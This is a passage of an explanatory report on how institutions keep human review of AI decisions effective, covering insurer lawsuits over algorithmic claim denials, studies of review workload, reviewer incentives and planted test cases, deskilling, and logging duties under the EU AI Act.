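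### Cigna and nH Predict

Cigna's denials, at a reported 1.2 seconds each, belong in the last row of the table. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) described an allegation that one of the insurer's medical directors rejected 60,000 claims in one month. A month has roughly 8,300 working minutes, so even a director who did nothing else would have had about eight seconds per claim.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the members who sued Cigna in California allege that its doctors used the PxDx program to deny thousands of claims together without meaningful medical review. One question in the case is whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that California insurance law requires, or only a person can. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna answered that the lawsuits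 were based on a misunderstanding of how the process works and when the company uses it.

The judge let part of the case go ahead, which at that stage meant only that he found those allegations plausible. Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, the algorithm had not evaluated their claims. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another plaintiff and left two. In a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 24 August, the parties asked for more time to finish briefing the court on class certification, which would allow the two plaintiffs to sue on behalf of other members.

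The other case shows that reviewers may not exercise judgment even when they have time. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. The patients were in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of American public health insurance for older people. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth wanted its staff to keep patients' stays in nursing facilities within 1% of the tool's estimate. For a 20-day stay, that allows a difference of less than five hours. Employees with such a target have a strong reason to agree with the tool, however long they spend on a file.

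UnitedHealth's documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their claims. The patients allege that the company used AI instead, and their surviving legal claims are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. When the patients asked who had developed the tool, the company objected that the question rested on the "faulty premise" that it does. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves the dispute over the tool's role for later.

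The same order requires UnitedHealth to hand over records since November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations. These records could show whether managers rewarded agreement with the tool. The company must also produce documents from its internal AI Review Board. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That increase alone doesn't prove that the tool caused the denials or that they were wrong. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of employees had taken part in decisions to end coverage, but their number doesn't prove that they exercised independent judgment.

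This lawsuit is also at an early stage. In May the court reset the timetable, making the patients' expert evidence on class certification due on 14 September (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence to the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Neither case had produced a ruling on whether the human review was genuine.

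### When output grows faster than the reviewers

An office that starts with enough reviewers may run short later, because AI can increase the amount of work to check without giving reviewers more time to check it. Software companies have already had this problem. Programmers submit each change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to help double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

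The company reached the target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

The human reviews that remained became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on around three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the example office's work grew in the same proportions, 45 reviewers would have 14.5 minutes for each of 310,000 decisions a year.

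He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and bug fixes after AI-written changes did not become noticeably more common. This is limited evidence in favour of automated review. The measures cover only a short period and miss security flaws, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen to adopt AI and had unlimited budgets for it. A wrongly refused benefit is also easier to miss than faulty software, which tends to break something that a user notices.

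Public software projects show similar gaps in review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests that AI agents wrote in popular projects, although a maintainer can read a change without recording it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) likewise reports that human review in AI developers' public code declines as signs of automation increase. Giving reviewers AI tools may not solve the problem. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but the results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulties of high review volume.

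### Four ways to staff a check

Besides changing the minutes per case, an office can change who reviews a case and in what order. The table compares four arrangements for the example office. The catch rates it is based on are assumptions for illustration, except the 70% for a single reviewer.

| Arrangement | Staff | Cost a year | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who sees the AI's decision first | 30 | $3 million | 1,400 | about $2,140 |
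| One reviewer, who decides before seeing the AI's answer | 45 | $4.5 million | 1,600 | about $2,810 |
| Two independent reviewers | 60 | $6 million | 1,650 to 1,820 | $3,300 to $3,640 |
| A quick first look, then specialists for doubtful cases | 16 | $1.9 million | 1,080 | about $1,760 |

Having a single reviewer start from the AI's decision is the cheapest way to give every case a full check, but it is also the most exposed to automation bias. To reduce that bias, the office can have the reviewer decide the case from the file and record that decision before seeing the AI's. The table assumes that a review done this way takes 45 minutes and that the share of errors caught rises to 80%. Catching the extra 200 errors would then cost $7,500 per error.

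Some indirect evidence supports having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research, in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them worse at spotting even obvious errors. But judging first does not stop people from abandoning their own answer. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* judged each image before they saw the AI's advice, and still switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. If the first answer is recorded, the office can at least see every switch and ask for a reason or send the case to someone else.

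Two reviewers who work separately catch more errors than one. If each misses 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9%, so the pair catches 1,820 of the 2,000 errors. In practice, there are some errors that everyone misses. If these make up half of the errors that one reviewer misses, the pair catches only about 1,650, and each additional error caught costs around $12,100. Reviewers who consult the same AI tool are not independent. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that several contractors lost their jobs grading AI answers because they had used AI to do the grading.

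The office also needs a rule for when the two reviewers disagree. Suppose each reviewer wrongly overturns one correct decision in 200, and either can overturn a decision alone. Adding the second reviewer would then catch at most 420 more errors but wrongly change about 490 more correct decisions, so the office would spend $3 million and end up with more wrong decisions overall. It could instead send the roughly 1,800 disagreements a year to a specialist, which would cost about $160,000 at $90 each.

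The escalation model uses specialists more widely. A first-line reviewer spends ten minutes on each case and passes the most doubtful 10% to a specialist, who spends an hour on each. The table is based on the assumption that the first line passes on 60% of the wrong decisions and that the specialists correct 90% of these. This is the cheapest of the four models, but it leaves 920 errors uncorrected. As with routing by confidence score, the office needs to check a random sample of the cases that the first line let through.

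An office can also reserve the expensive arrangements for risky cases, as the Swedish mammography trial did with its second reader. In the earlier routing example, having a second person independently review the 10,000 lowest-confidence cases would catch up to about 250 more errors for $300,000, or $1,190 each. That is a sixth of the cost per additional error caught when two people check every case.

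### Errors that one case does not reveal

These arrangements all depend on a wrong decision looking wrong to someone who examines it closely. A discriminatory decision often doesn't look wrong on its own, because the pattern may show only across many cases.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some participants used an AI that the researchers had programmed to be fair, and others used a "generic" AI that discriminated. The researchers then held interviews and workshops with some participants, and consulted policymakers and experts on fair AI.

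Gaudeul and colleagues reported in a conference summary that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Participants' oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still affected them. According to the European Commission's abstract, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness in the interviews.

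These professionals departed from the advice in 45% of cases, but they rejected fair and unfair advice equally often. By the earlier arithmetic, reviewers who overturn right and wrong decisions at the same rate reduce errors only when the AI is wrong more than half the time. The comparison is rough, because the experiment measured bias across groups and not errors in single cases, but it suggests that longer case reviews would do little to reduce discrimination. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the centre's policy unit, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough and may even perpetuate discrimination. A deployer would do better to test the system for bias before using it, have someone compare outcomes across groups, and give reviewers written guidance on when to override the system.

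### Keeping reviewers able to do the work

A reviewer who decides a case before seeing the AI's answer needs to know how to decide it without help. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article published by the World Economic Forum, argues that oversight work erodes this skill because reviewers no longer practise it. For example, a lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI may get worse at noticing when a clause is missing. There is still little direct evidence for this effect.

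The best-known study comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that experienced doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection aid and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

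A fall of six percentage points within months is worrying, but the study was observational, so the AI may not have caused it. The two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The centres' total number of examinations, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so heavier workloads could explain part of the fall. The study also does not show how long the effect lasts, or whether caseworkers would lose their skills in the same way.

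The usual remedy is for reviewers to regularly decide cases without the AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. Suppose the example office's 30 reviewers spend a tenth of their time deciding cases from scratch, at an hour per case. They would decide 5,000 cases in the time it takes to review 10,000. To handle the other 5,000, the office would need another 1.5 reviewers, costing $150,000 a year. If the office draws the practice cases at random, it can also estimate the AI's error rate by comparing the AI's decisions with those of reviewers who have not seen them.

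Rotating staff between review and other casework relieves tedium, and it preserves their skill if the other job involves deciding cases without AI. However, they work more slowly after each move. If every reviewer moves once a year and works at half speed for two weeks, the office loses about 1,100 hours, worth roughly $68,000.

Junior posts are harder to protect, because the AI can often do a beginner's work more cheaply. But today's reviewers learned to recognise a bad decision by making decisions themselves. If three of the 30 reviewers leave each year and each replacement needs two years of casework before reviewing, the office needs six trainees at any time. If each trainee costs $70,000 a year and does work worth $30,000, the net cost is $240,000 a year. Together the three remedies would add about 15% to the $3 million bill for reviews.

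An office that cuts its trainees saves money immediately but runs short of reviewers years later, probably under a different manager. It may then have to hire people who already have the skill. McClune writes that some companies have already rehired senior staff they had let go, often at higher rates, to supervise the software that replaced them. McClune also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of employees replaced by AI.

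## Paying reviewers to stay alert when errors are rare

A reviewer with enough time and skill may still approve decisions without checking them. At the example office, each reviewer handles 15 cases a day and sees a wrong decision about once every three days. If the AI's error rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, the reviewer would see one only every 33 working days. A reviewer who approved everything unread would then be right 99.8% of the time, and a manager who looked only at results could hardly distinguish that reviewer from a careful one.

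### The contracting paradox

An employer usually cannot see how much effort a reviewer makes, but it can pay for correct results. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the Wharton business school, showed that this becomes expensive when the AI is almost always right. Effort then seldom changes the result, so a reward for correct results gives reviewers little reason to try, and the employer has to raise the reward steeply as errors become rarer. Bastani and Cachon called this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox".

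A partly AI-generated summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three ways a rational firm might respond, even where people and AI together would produce the best results. The firm might limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI because more frequent errors keep people engaged.

Choosing a less accurate AI can make sense within a narrow range. Suppose the example office can afford to keep its reviewers alert when the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, but not when it is wrong in 1%. If reviewers catch 70% of the worse AI's errors, 600 wrong decisions remain each year, compared with 1,000 for the better AI without an effective check. But an AI with an error rate of 0.2% would leave only 200 with no check at all, so relying on the AI alone can be reasonable if the office has measured the AI's error rate.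 *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a related result by Guan and colleagues, that the most accurate machine may not give the best overall performance because people respond to it.

A firm can also keep its workers but stop asking them for careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker whose careful work always succeeds and whose merely adequate work sometimes fails. To make careful work worthwhile, pay for success must be at least the extra effort it takes, measured in money, divided by the chance that adequate work fails. If that extra effort is valued at 1 and adequate work fails one time in ten, pay must be at least 10. They assume that AI saves more effort on adequate work than on careful work, which they support with studies of writing and customer service. If AI raises the value of the extra effort to 1.5, pay must rise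 to at least 15. The firm may then switch to a low-paid, low-effort job, such as signing decisions at a benefits office, even though careful work would create more value.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes the same kind of free-riding in finance. Better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so it takes higher pay to prevent shirking.

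### Why pay for accuracy becomes so expensive

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show that the problem extends well beyond simple rewards. In their model, p is again the AI's error rate, but the catch rate q(e) depends on the effort e that the reviewer chooses, from 0 (copying the AI) to 1 (checking as thoroughly as possible). Effort has a cost c(e), and each further bit of effort costs at least as much as the last. Each further bit also raises the catch rate by no more than the last, until it reaches 100% at full effort. The reviewer never makes a correct output wrong, so the share of results that remain wrong is p(1 − q(e)), as in the earlier arithmetic.

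The reviewer knows the pay rule, the error rate and how effort affects the catch rate, and chooses the level of effort that best balances expected pay against the burden of that effort. Pay cannot fall below zero.

Suppose the employer pays R for each correct result. Effort makes a difference only when the AI is wrong, so a little more of it raises the chance of a correct result by p × q'(e), where q'(e) is the rate at which the catch rate rises with effort. The reviewer adds effort until the extra expected pay equals the extra cost, c'(e):

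R × p × q'(e) = c'(e), or equivalently R = c'(e) / (p × q'(e)).

If p falls to a tenth of its old value, R must become ten times as large. Yin and colleagues prove that this holds for every linear rule when reviewers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average pay. To sustain any given level of effort, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p.

For example, let q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and suppose the office wants an effort of 0.7, which gives its usual catch rate of 70%. The required reward per correct case is then 0.7/p, which is 35 when p is 2% and 350 when p is 0.2%. The effort costs the reviewer only 0.245 at either value of p.

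Paying reviewers only for correct results in a random sample doesn't solve the problem, because the AI is also right in nearly all of the sampled cases. Paying them for agreeing with one another doesn't solve it either, since two people who both copy the AI will always agree. Routing the AI's least confident cases to reviewers does help. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong in 12% of the 10,000 least confident cases, so the reward would be about 5.8 instead of 35.

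The second theorem covers every pay rule that depends only on observed accuracy and never pays less for more correct results. This includes nonlinear rules, such as a large prize for a nearly perfect record. Under any of these rules, expected pay must still grow without limit as p approaches zero, though the guaranteed growth is much slower. For risk-neutral reviewers, the minimum expected pay rises with the logarithm of 1/p.

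As an AI improves, the accuracy of lazy and careful reviewers becomes more alike. When the AI errs 2% of the time, a reviewer who copies it is right 98% of the time, and one who catches 70% of its errors is right 99.4% of the time. When the AI errs 0.2% of the time, the figures are 99.8% and 99.94%. The pay rule therefore has to reward careful work within a narrower range of accuracy, just below 100%. Each time the error rate halves, pay has to rise by roughly the same amount again within half the remaining range, so the total grows without limit.

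This result describes the limit as the error rate approaches zero, and its proof assumes that a single pay rule must work at every error rate. It doesn't tell an office with a 2% error rate how much the best rule would cost if it judged reviewers on a whole year's cases.

The ban on negative pay also matters a great deal. A fine of 35 for each uncorrected error would give a reviewer the same incentive as a reward of 35 for each correct case. At an effort of 0.7, the expected fine would be only 0.21 per case, and it would stay at 0.21 if p fell to 0.2% and the fine rose to 350. But few employees would accept such a contract, because a single fine of 35 would equal the cost of their effort on about 143 cases, or nearly two weeks' work, and a fine of 350 would equal 95 working days' effort. If the office discovered only one missed error in ten, each fine would have to be ten times as large.

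### Planted cases

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer insert "sentinel tasks", which are cases with a known, deliberate error, rather than rely on the AI's natural errors. The reviewer earns a bonus b for correcting a sentinel task and fixed pay for ordinary cases. Each case has probability ρ (rho) of being a sentinel task. The reviewer knows ρ and b but can't tell which cases are sentinel tasks.

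The reviewer's best effort then satisfies

ρ × μ(b) × q'(e) = c'(e),

where μ(b) is the value the reviewer places on the bonus. For a risk-neutral reviewer, μ(b) is simply b. The left side is the expected gain from a little more effort, and the right side is its cost. The error rate p no longer appears, because the employer decides how often effort leads to a bonus.

In the same example, if 5% of cases are planted, an effort of 0.7 requires 0.05 × b = 0.7, so the bonus b is 14. The reviewer earns it on 70% of planted cases, so the expected cost per case is 0.05 × 0.7 × 14 = 0.49, whatever p is.

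The example office could add 5,000 planted cases a year to its 100,000 real ones. At $30 per review, they would cost about $150,000 in staff time. If one unit in the example is worth $1, the bonuses would add about $50,000:

| | p = 2% | p = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each correct case | $35 | $350 |
| Cost of these rewards a year | $3.5 million | $35 million |
| Bonus for each planted error caught | $14 | $14 |
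| Cost of planted cases and bonuses a year | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The rewards for correct cases could replace the $3 million that the office already pays for reviews, while the planted cases and bonuses would add to that cost. Paying for accuracy is therefore not prohibitively expensive at an error rate of 2%, although the office would also have to find out which results are correct. At an error rate of 0.2%, it is far too expensive.

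With planted cases, paying reviewers to stay alert costs the same however rare errors are, but their effort catches fewer errors when there are fewer to find. If reviewers would catch only 20% of errors without the bonus, the extra $200,000 catches another 1,000 errors when the error rate p is 2%, at $200 each. When p is 0.2%, it catches only 100 more, at $2,000 each. In both cases, the office also has to pay for the reviews themselves.

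The office can save staff time by planting fewer cases and paying a larger bonus for each. If it planted 1% instead of 5%, the bonus would rise from 14 to 70 and the expected payout per case would stay the same. But a reviewer's bonuses would depend more on luck, so a reviewer who dislikes risk would need an even larger bonus to make the same effort.

Planted cases also measure the catch rate, which the office has so far only assumed. If reviewers caught 3,500 of 5,000 planted cases, the office would know its catch rate for that kind of error to within about 1.3 percentage points. Each of its 30 reviewers would see about 167 planted cases a year, enough to estimate that reviewer's rate to within about seven points. One month would provide too few cases to justify disciplining a reviewer.

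The researchers tested their method by estimating statistics from an election survey and a set of protein data. They report that it cut the labelling budget needed for a given precision by about 80% for the survey and 70% for the protein data. However, the reviewers were simulated to behave as the researchers' model assumes, so the experiments don't show how real people would respond to the bonus.

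### False bombs at airports

Airports have long planted fake threats for baggage screeners to find. Screeners examine X-ray images for bombs, guns and knives, which they hardly ever see. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they become more inclined to answer that nothing is there. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts prerecorded images of threats into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. The system immediately tells the screener whether they found or missed the threat, and records the result.

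*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the system. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport in the study, screeners found 88% of the projected threats.

This is good evidence that an organisation can run planted cases for years as part of routine work, but weaker evidence that planted cases improve the detection of real threats. The 88% covers only projected images, and the study did not compare these screeners with others who worked without projection. The airports in these accounts also rely on feedback and retraining rather than a bonus for each hit, so they don't test Yin and colleagues' formula.

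They do suggest that planted cases can work without a bonus. Regular feedback helps motivate reviewers, and planting makes errors less rare. With 5,000 planted cases, a reviewer at the example office would see an error about once a day instead of once every three days.

The same study had 51 screeners rate how realistic the projected threats were in 600 images from the airport's machines. After the researchers corrected for how they had sampled the images, 24% showed a threat that was visibly out of place, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In 26%, the scenario was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third of the images had at least one of these faults. The rate was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into bags.

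A later experiment measured how much such faults help screeners. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search images from the same set, a quarter of which contained a threat. Threats were easier to find when they lay at an odd angle to the other items, but not when they seemed to pass through them. The researchers estimated that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. Unrealistic planted threats therefore made screeners look slightly better than they were, but did not make the measurement useless.

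### Where planted cases can fail

The same problem would be harder for a benefits office, because its reviewers have half an hour to notice something odd about a file. Yin and colleagues' formula still works if reviewers can only guess which cases are planted, as long as it uses the chance they assign to an ordinary case being a plant. In the example, if reviewers put that chance at 4% instead of 5%, their effort on ordinary cases falls from 0.7 to 0.56, and the office catches 1,120 real errors instead of 1,400. If they can recognise every plant before making an effort, the bonus gives them no reason to check anything else, and the office would see an excellent catch rate on its plants while reviewers ignored the real errors.

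The most convincing planted errors are the AI's own past mistakes, which reviewers have already corrected. But the example office corrects only 1,400 errors a year, so collecting 5,000 different ones would take more than three years. If p fell to 0.2%, it would take about 36 years. The office would have to reuse errors or invent new ones, and invented errors are easier to recognise. A more accurate AI therefore makes realistic plants scarcer, though it does not change the bonus.

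Tests built from past mistakes have another weakness because they contain only errors that somebody noticed. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) discusses planting errors in research produced by AI, such as a wrong sign or an unsuitable statistical test. It warns that planted errors measure detection of the planted types, "not of errors no one thought to seed". If the AI misreads one employer's pay slips and no reviewer has noticed, a test built from past corrections will not include that mistake. Institutions therefore still need the random checks described earlier for cases where the AI is confident, preferably done by someone who decides the case without seeing the AI's answer.

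A bonus for finding errors may also make reviewers see errors that are not there. The model rules this out by assuming that reviewers never change a correct output. At the example office, overturning just 1% of correct decisions would create 980 new errors a year, offsetting most of the 1,400 it corrects. The office should therefore include cases it knows are correct and count how often reviewers change them, so that reviewers don't profit from objecting indiscriminately.

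A planted error must never reach a real person. The cheapest method is to falsify the AI's answer in a live claim, because this needs no extra review. But if reviewers missed 30% of 5,000 such errors, the office would cause 1,500 wrong decisions, more than the genuine errors it corrects. Software could restore the AI's original answer, but nobody would have checked that answer. It is safer to build planted cases from closed files, with the names changed, and keep them out of the payment system. The $150,000 estimate assumes extra cases of this kind but excludes the cost of preparing them.

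Money is not the only reason people check. The formula assumes that a reviewer would make no effort without a bonus, but many caseworkers care whether a family gets its benefit. If professional pride alone would produce an effort of 0.5 in the example, the bonus needed to reach 0.7 falls from 14 to 4. But if constant testing made reviewers feel distrusted and care less about ordinary cases, the bonus would first have to make up for that loss. Yin and colleagues recommend fair wages, transparent policies and respect for workers' autonomy. The office should tell reviewers that planted cases exist and how it uses the results, which they also need to know for the incentive to work.

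### Small differences in ability, large differences in behaviour

The same bonus may also affect similar reviewers very differently. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. The worker weighs the personal benefit of success against the effort the work takes. The institution usually loses more than the worker when the task goes wrong.

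In this model, an arbitrarily small difference in ability can move a worker from one way of working to another. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks handed to the AI, so the best share is either none or all. In the paper's example, the worker alone succeeds 75% of the time and the AI alone 65%. A quick worker, for whom doing a task takes 1 unit of effort, does every task alone when their checking ability is just below a certain level, but just above that level hands every task to the AI and catches about 35% of its errors.

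Overall success hardly changes at that point, but it can drop sharply for a poor checker. In the same setting, the worker's advantage over the AI is worth 1.4 units to the worker. If doing a task alone costs 1.3 units, a poor checker does it. If it costs 1.5, the same person hands it to the AI and checks nothing, and success falls from 75% to 65%. A better AI can make this worse by leading more poor checkers to hand over their work. Each worker is choosing the option with the highest payoff, without any bias or mistake.

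The jump is abrupt partly because of the model's assumptions, and it became a gradual shift when Huang and colleagues added a cost that grows with the share of work handed over. To show how the model can be fitted to data, they used one clinician's diagnoses of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician got all 14 possible findings right in 44.7% of cases. With the AI, the clinician did so in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone scored 36.8%. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. The example illustrates the calculation, but one clinician and 38 cases are too little data to validate the theory.

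The researchers also consider paying for the checking itself where the employer can observe it. In the model, this makes more workers check what they hand over, though the effect depends on their ability. In an office, real checking would be hard to observe, because a reviewer can open a file without reading it.

If reviewers differ this much, an office's average catch rate can be misleading. Twenty reviewers who catch 95% of errors and ten who catch 20% also average 70%. The example office could use a year's planted cases to tell the two groups apart, then retrain the ten or give them other work instead of raising everyone's bonus.

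## Records and software that help people check

The example office could learn from planted cases that ten of its reviewers miss most errors, but not why. The ten may never open the claim file, they may misread it, or their screen may leave out the document that matters. To find out, the office needs a record of what each reviewer saw and did. It also needs a record of what the AI did, because a claimant may dispute a refusal months later, when nobody remembers the case.

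### What a record has to contain

Suppose the office refuses a woman's claim in March 2027, using software that it buys from a developer. The software sends her details to a language model that a third company hosts, and a reviewer confirms the result. To reconstruct the refusal in October, someone would need six things:

| What the record holds | What it helps to establish | Who has it in this example |
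|---|---|---|
| Her details and documents as they stood in March | Whether the facts were right | The office |
| The version of the model and its settings | Which system produced the answer | The hosting company |
| The instructions to the model, the rules and the thresholds | How the facts led to a refusal | The developer |
| The AI's output and any confidence score | What the AI recommended | The office and the developer |
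| What the reviewer's screen showed | Whether the reviewer could have noticed an error | Perhaps nobody |
| What the reviewer opened and changed, and why | Whether the reviewer checked anything | The office, in part |

Running the claim through the system again in October would not replace the record. When Yorke put the same 1,200 parliamentary questions to GPT-4o five times with identical settings, 5.4% of them received more than one label. Yorke had also requested the model by a general name instead of a dated version, and so could not separate the effect of different settings from changes in the model in a comparison with runs from five months earlier. The raw outputs of those earlier runs were lost with the cloud environment that stored them.

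A summary written after a decision has a similar weakness, since it can be plausible without describing how the decision was made. Seck (2026) therefore argues in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* that each step should produce its own record as it happens.

The reviewer's actions are the part of a record most easily left out. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* points out that current logs focus on system events such as inputs, outputs and model versions, whereas many serious failures arise from how people and the AI share the work. It proposes that logs also record when authority passes between the AI and a person, where oversight took place, how people corrected mistakes and who owned the final decision. The IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, similarly argues that an organisation chart does not prove that oversight exists. Better evidence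 would name the reviewer and state what they may decide, what should make them intervene and whom they then contact.

Some of this is technically easy to collect. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) describes software that stores each request to an AI assistant together with the state of the work, the answer and the user's assessment of it. The researchers recorded about 800 exchanges by 35 students over a semester. This shows that joint records are feasible in a classroom, but not that they help anyone find errors in casework. A record of the reviewer's objection also does not prove that the objection had any effect. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes a review that only notes a rejection from one that stops the rejected action. The office should therefore record what it paid as well as what the reviewer decided.

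### The EU's logging rules, and who holds the evidence

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The developer of a benefits system has to work out which events are "relevant".

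Solozobov (2026) notes in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* that Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. In the European Commission's text, Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, but only for logs "under their control", and other laws may set a different period. Six months can be too short. The Cigna patient waited seven months before an outside doctor reviewed the blood test and found it justified.

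A log can meet these rules and still be of little use. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that if a record lacks the information needed to answer a question, it cannot show that effective oversight of that question was possible. For example, an entry reading "approved, 14:02" satisfies a duty to record events but doesn't show whether the reviewer had the pay slips.

In October 2027 the woman asks why the office refused her claim. As the deployer, the office owes her an explanation, but its records show only her claim and the output "refuse". Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes this situation as common. Businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds that shaped the result. The office asks the developer, which can supply its current prompt but has changed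 it twice since March. The developer asks the hosting company, which has since replaced the model. Each company may have acted lawfully, but nobody can tell which configuration produced the refusal.

Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the EU AI Act's right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, but the duties on logging and technical documentation that could support an explanation have been postponed to December 2027. For 16 months, deployers may therefore owe explanations while developers have no matching duty to build systems that record the evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a 2026 paper on investigating AI incidents, adds that the Act suggests a need to prove which model version was running but does not define how.

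Even a full list of a system's steps may not identify the one that mattered. Many newer systems work in stages, such as looking up a claimant's income, reading the policy and then issuing a decision. Mahale built a four-step example in which a lookup affects the outcome and two other steps have no effect. One way to measure a step's influence is to redo it and all the later steps, then see how the average outcome changes. By that measure, an irrelevant first step had exactly as much influence as the lookup, because redoing the first step also meant redoing the lookup.

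The remedy is to reuse the original random numbers in the later steps. Irrelevant steps then score zero, but this works only if somebody saved the numbers. Even then, the lookup scored zero in about one run in ten, because the final step reversed its result and its direct and indirect effects cancelled out. This is a toy mathematical example, and Mahale had no live system to test it on. It is still a reason to be suspicious when a developer names "the step that caused" a refusal without explaining how they know. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that when several AI agents from different companies share the work, no single log contains the complete decision.

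The office can solve much of this problem when it buys the software. Its contract could require the vendor to record the model version and prompt version with every output, give notice before changing either, and keep these records for as long as claimants can appeal.

### Public registers of algorithms

A public register shows which systems an agency uses. The Netherlands runs a national register of government algorithms, and British public bodies publish entries under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. An entry typically gives the system's purpose, the responsible organisation, the data it uses, the role people play in the decision and the known risks. Entries describe systems rather than individual decisions, so people can't look up their own cases in the register.

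Registers can reveal a system before it is finished. Yorke cites the British entry for Consult, a tool being developed to extract themes from responses to government consultations and present them to policymakers. Before ministers rely on such a tool, a researcher who knows about it can ask how it was tested. The entry alone doesn't prove that the themes are right, because agencies write their own entries.

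For the same reason, a register's completeness is hard to judge. An agency with no entry may have no algorithm, or it may not have filed. The AI Act attaches a stronger consequence to a missing entry. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, a public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the EU database must not use it and must tell the developer or distributor. That rule gives agencies a reason to check the database, though it still depends on someone classifying the system as high-risk.

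### What to show the reviewer

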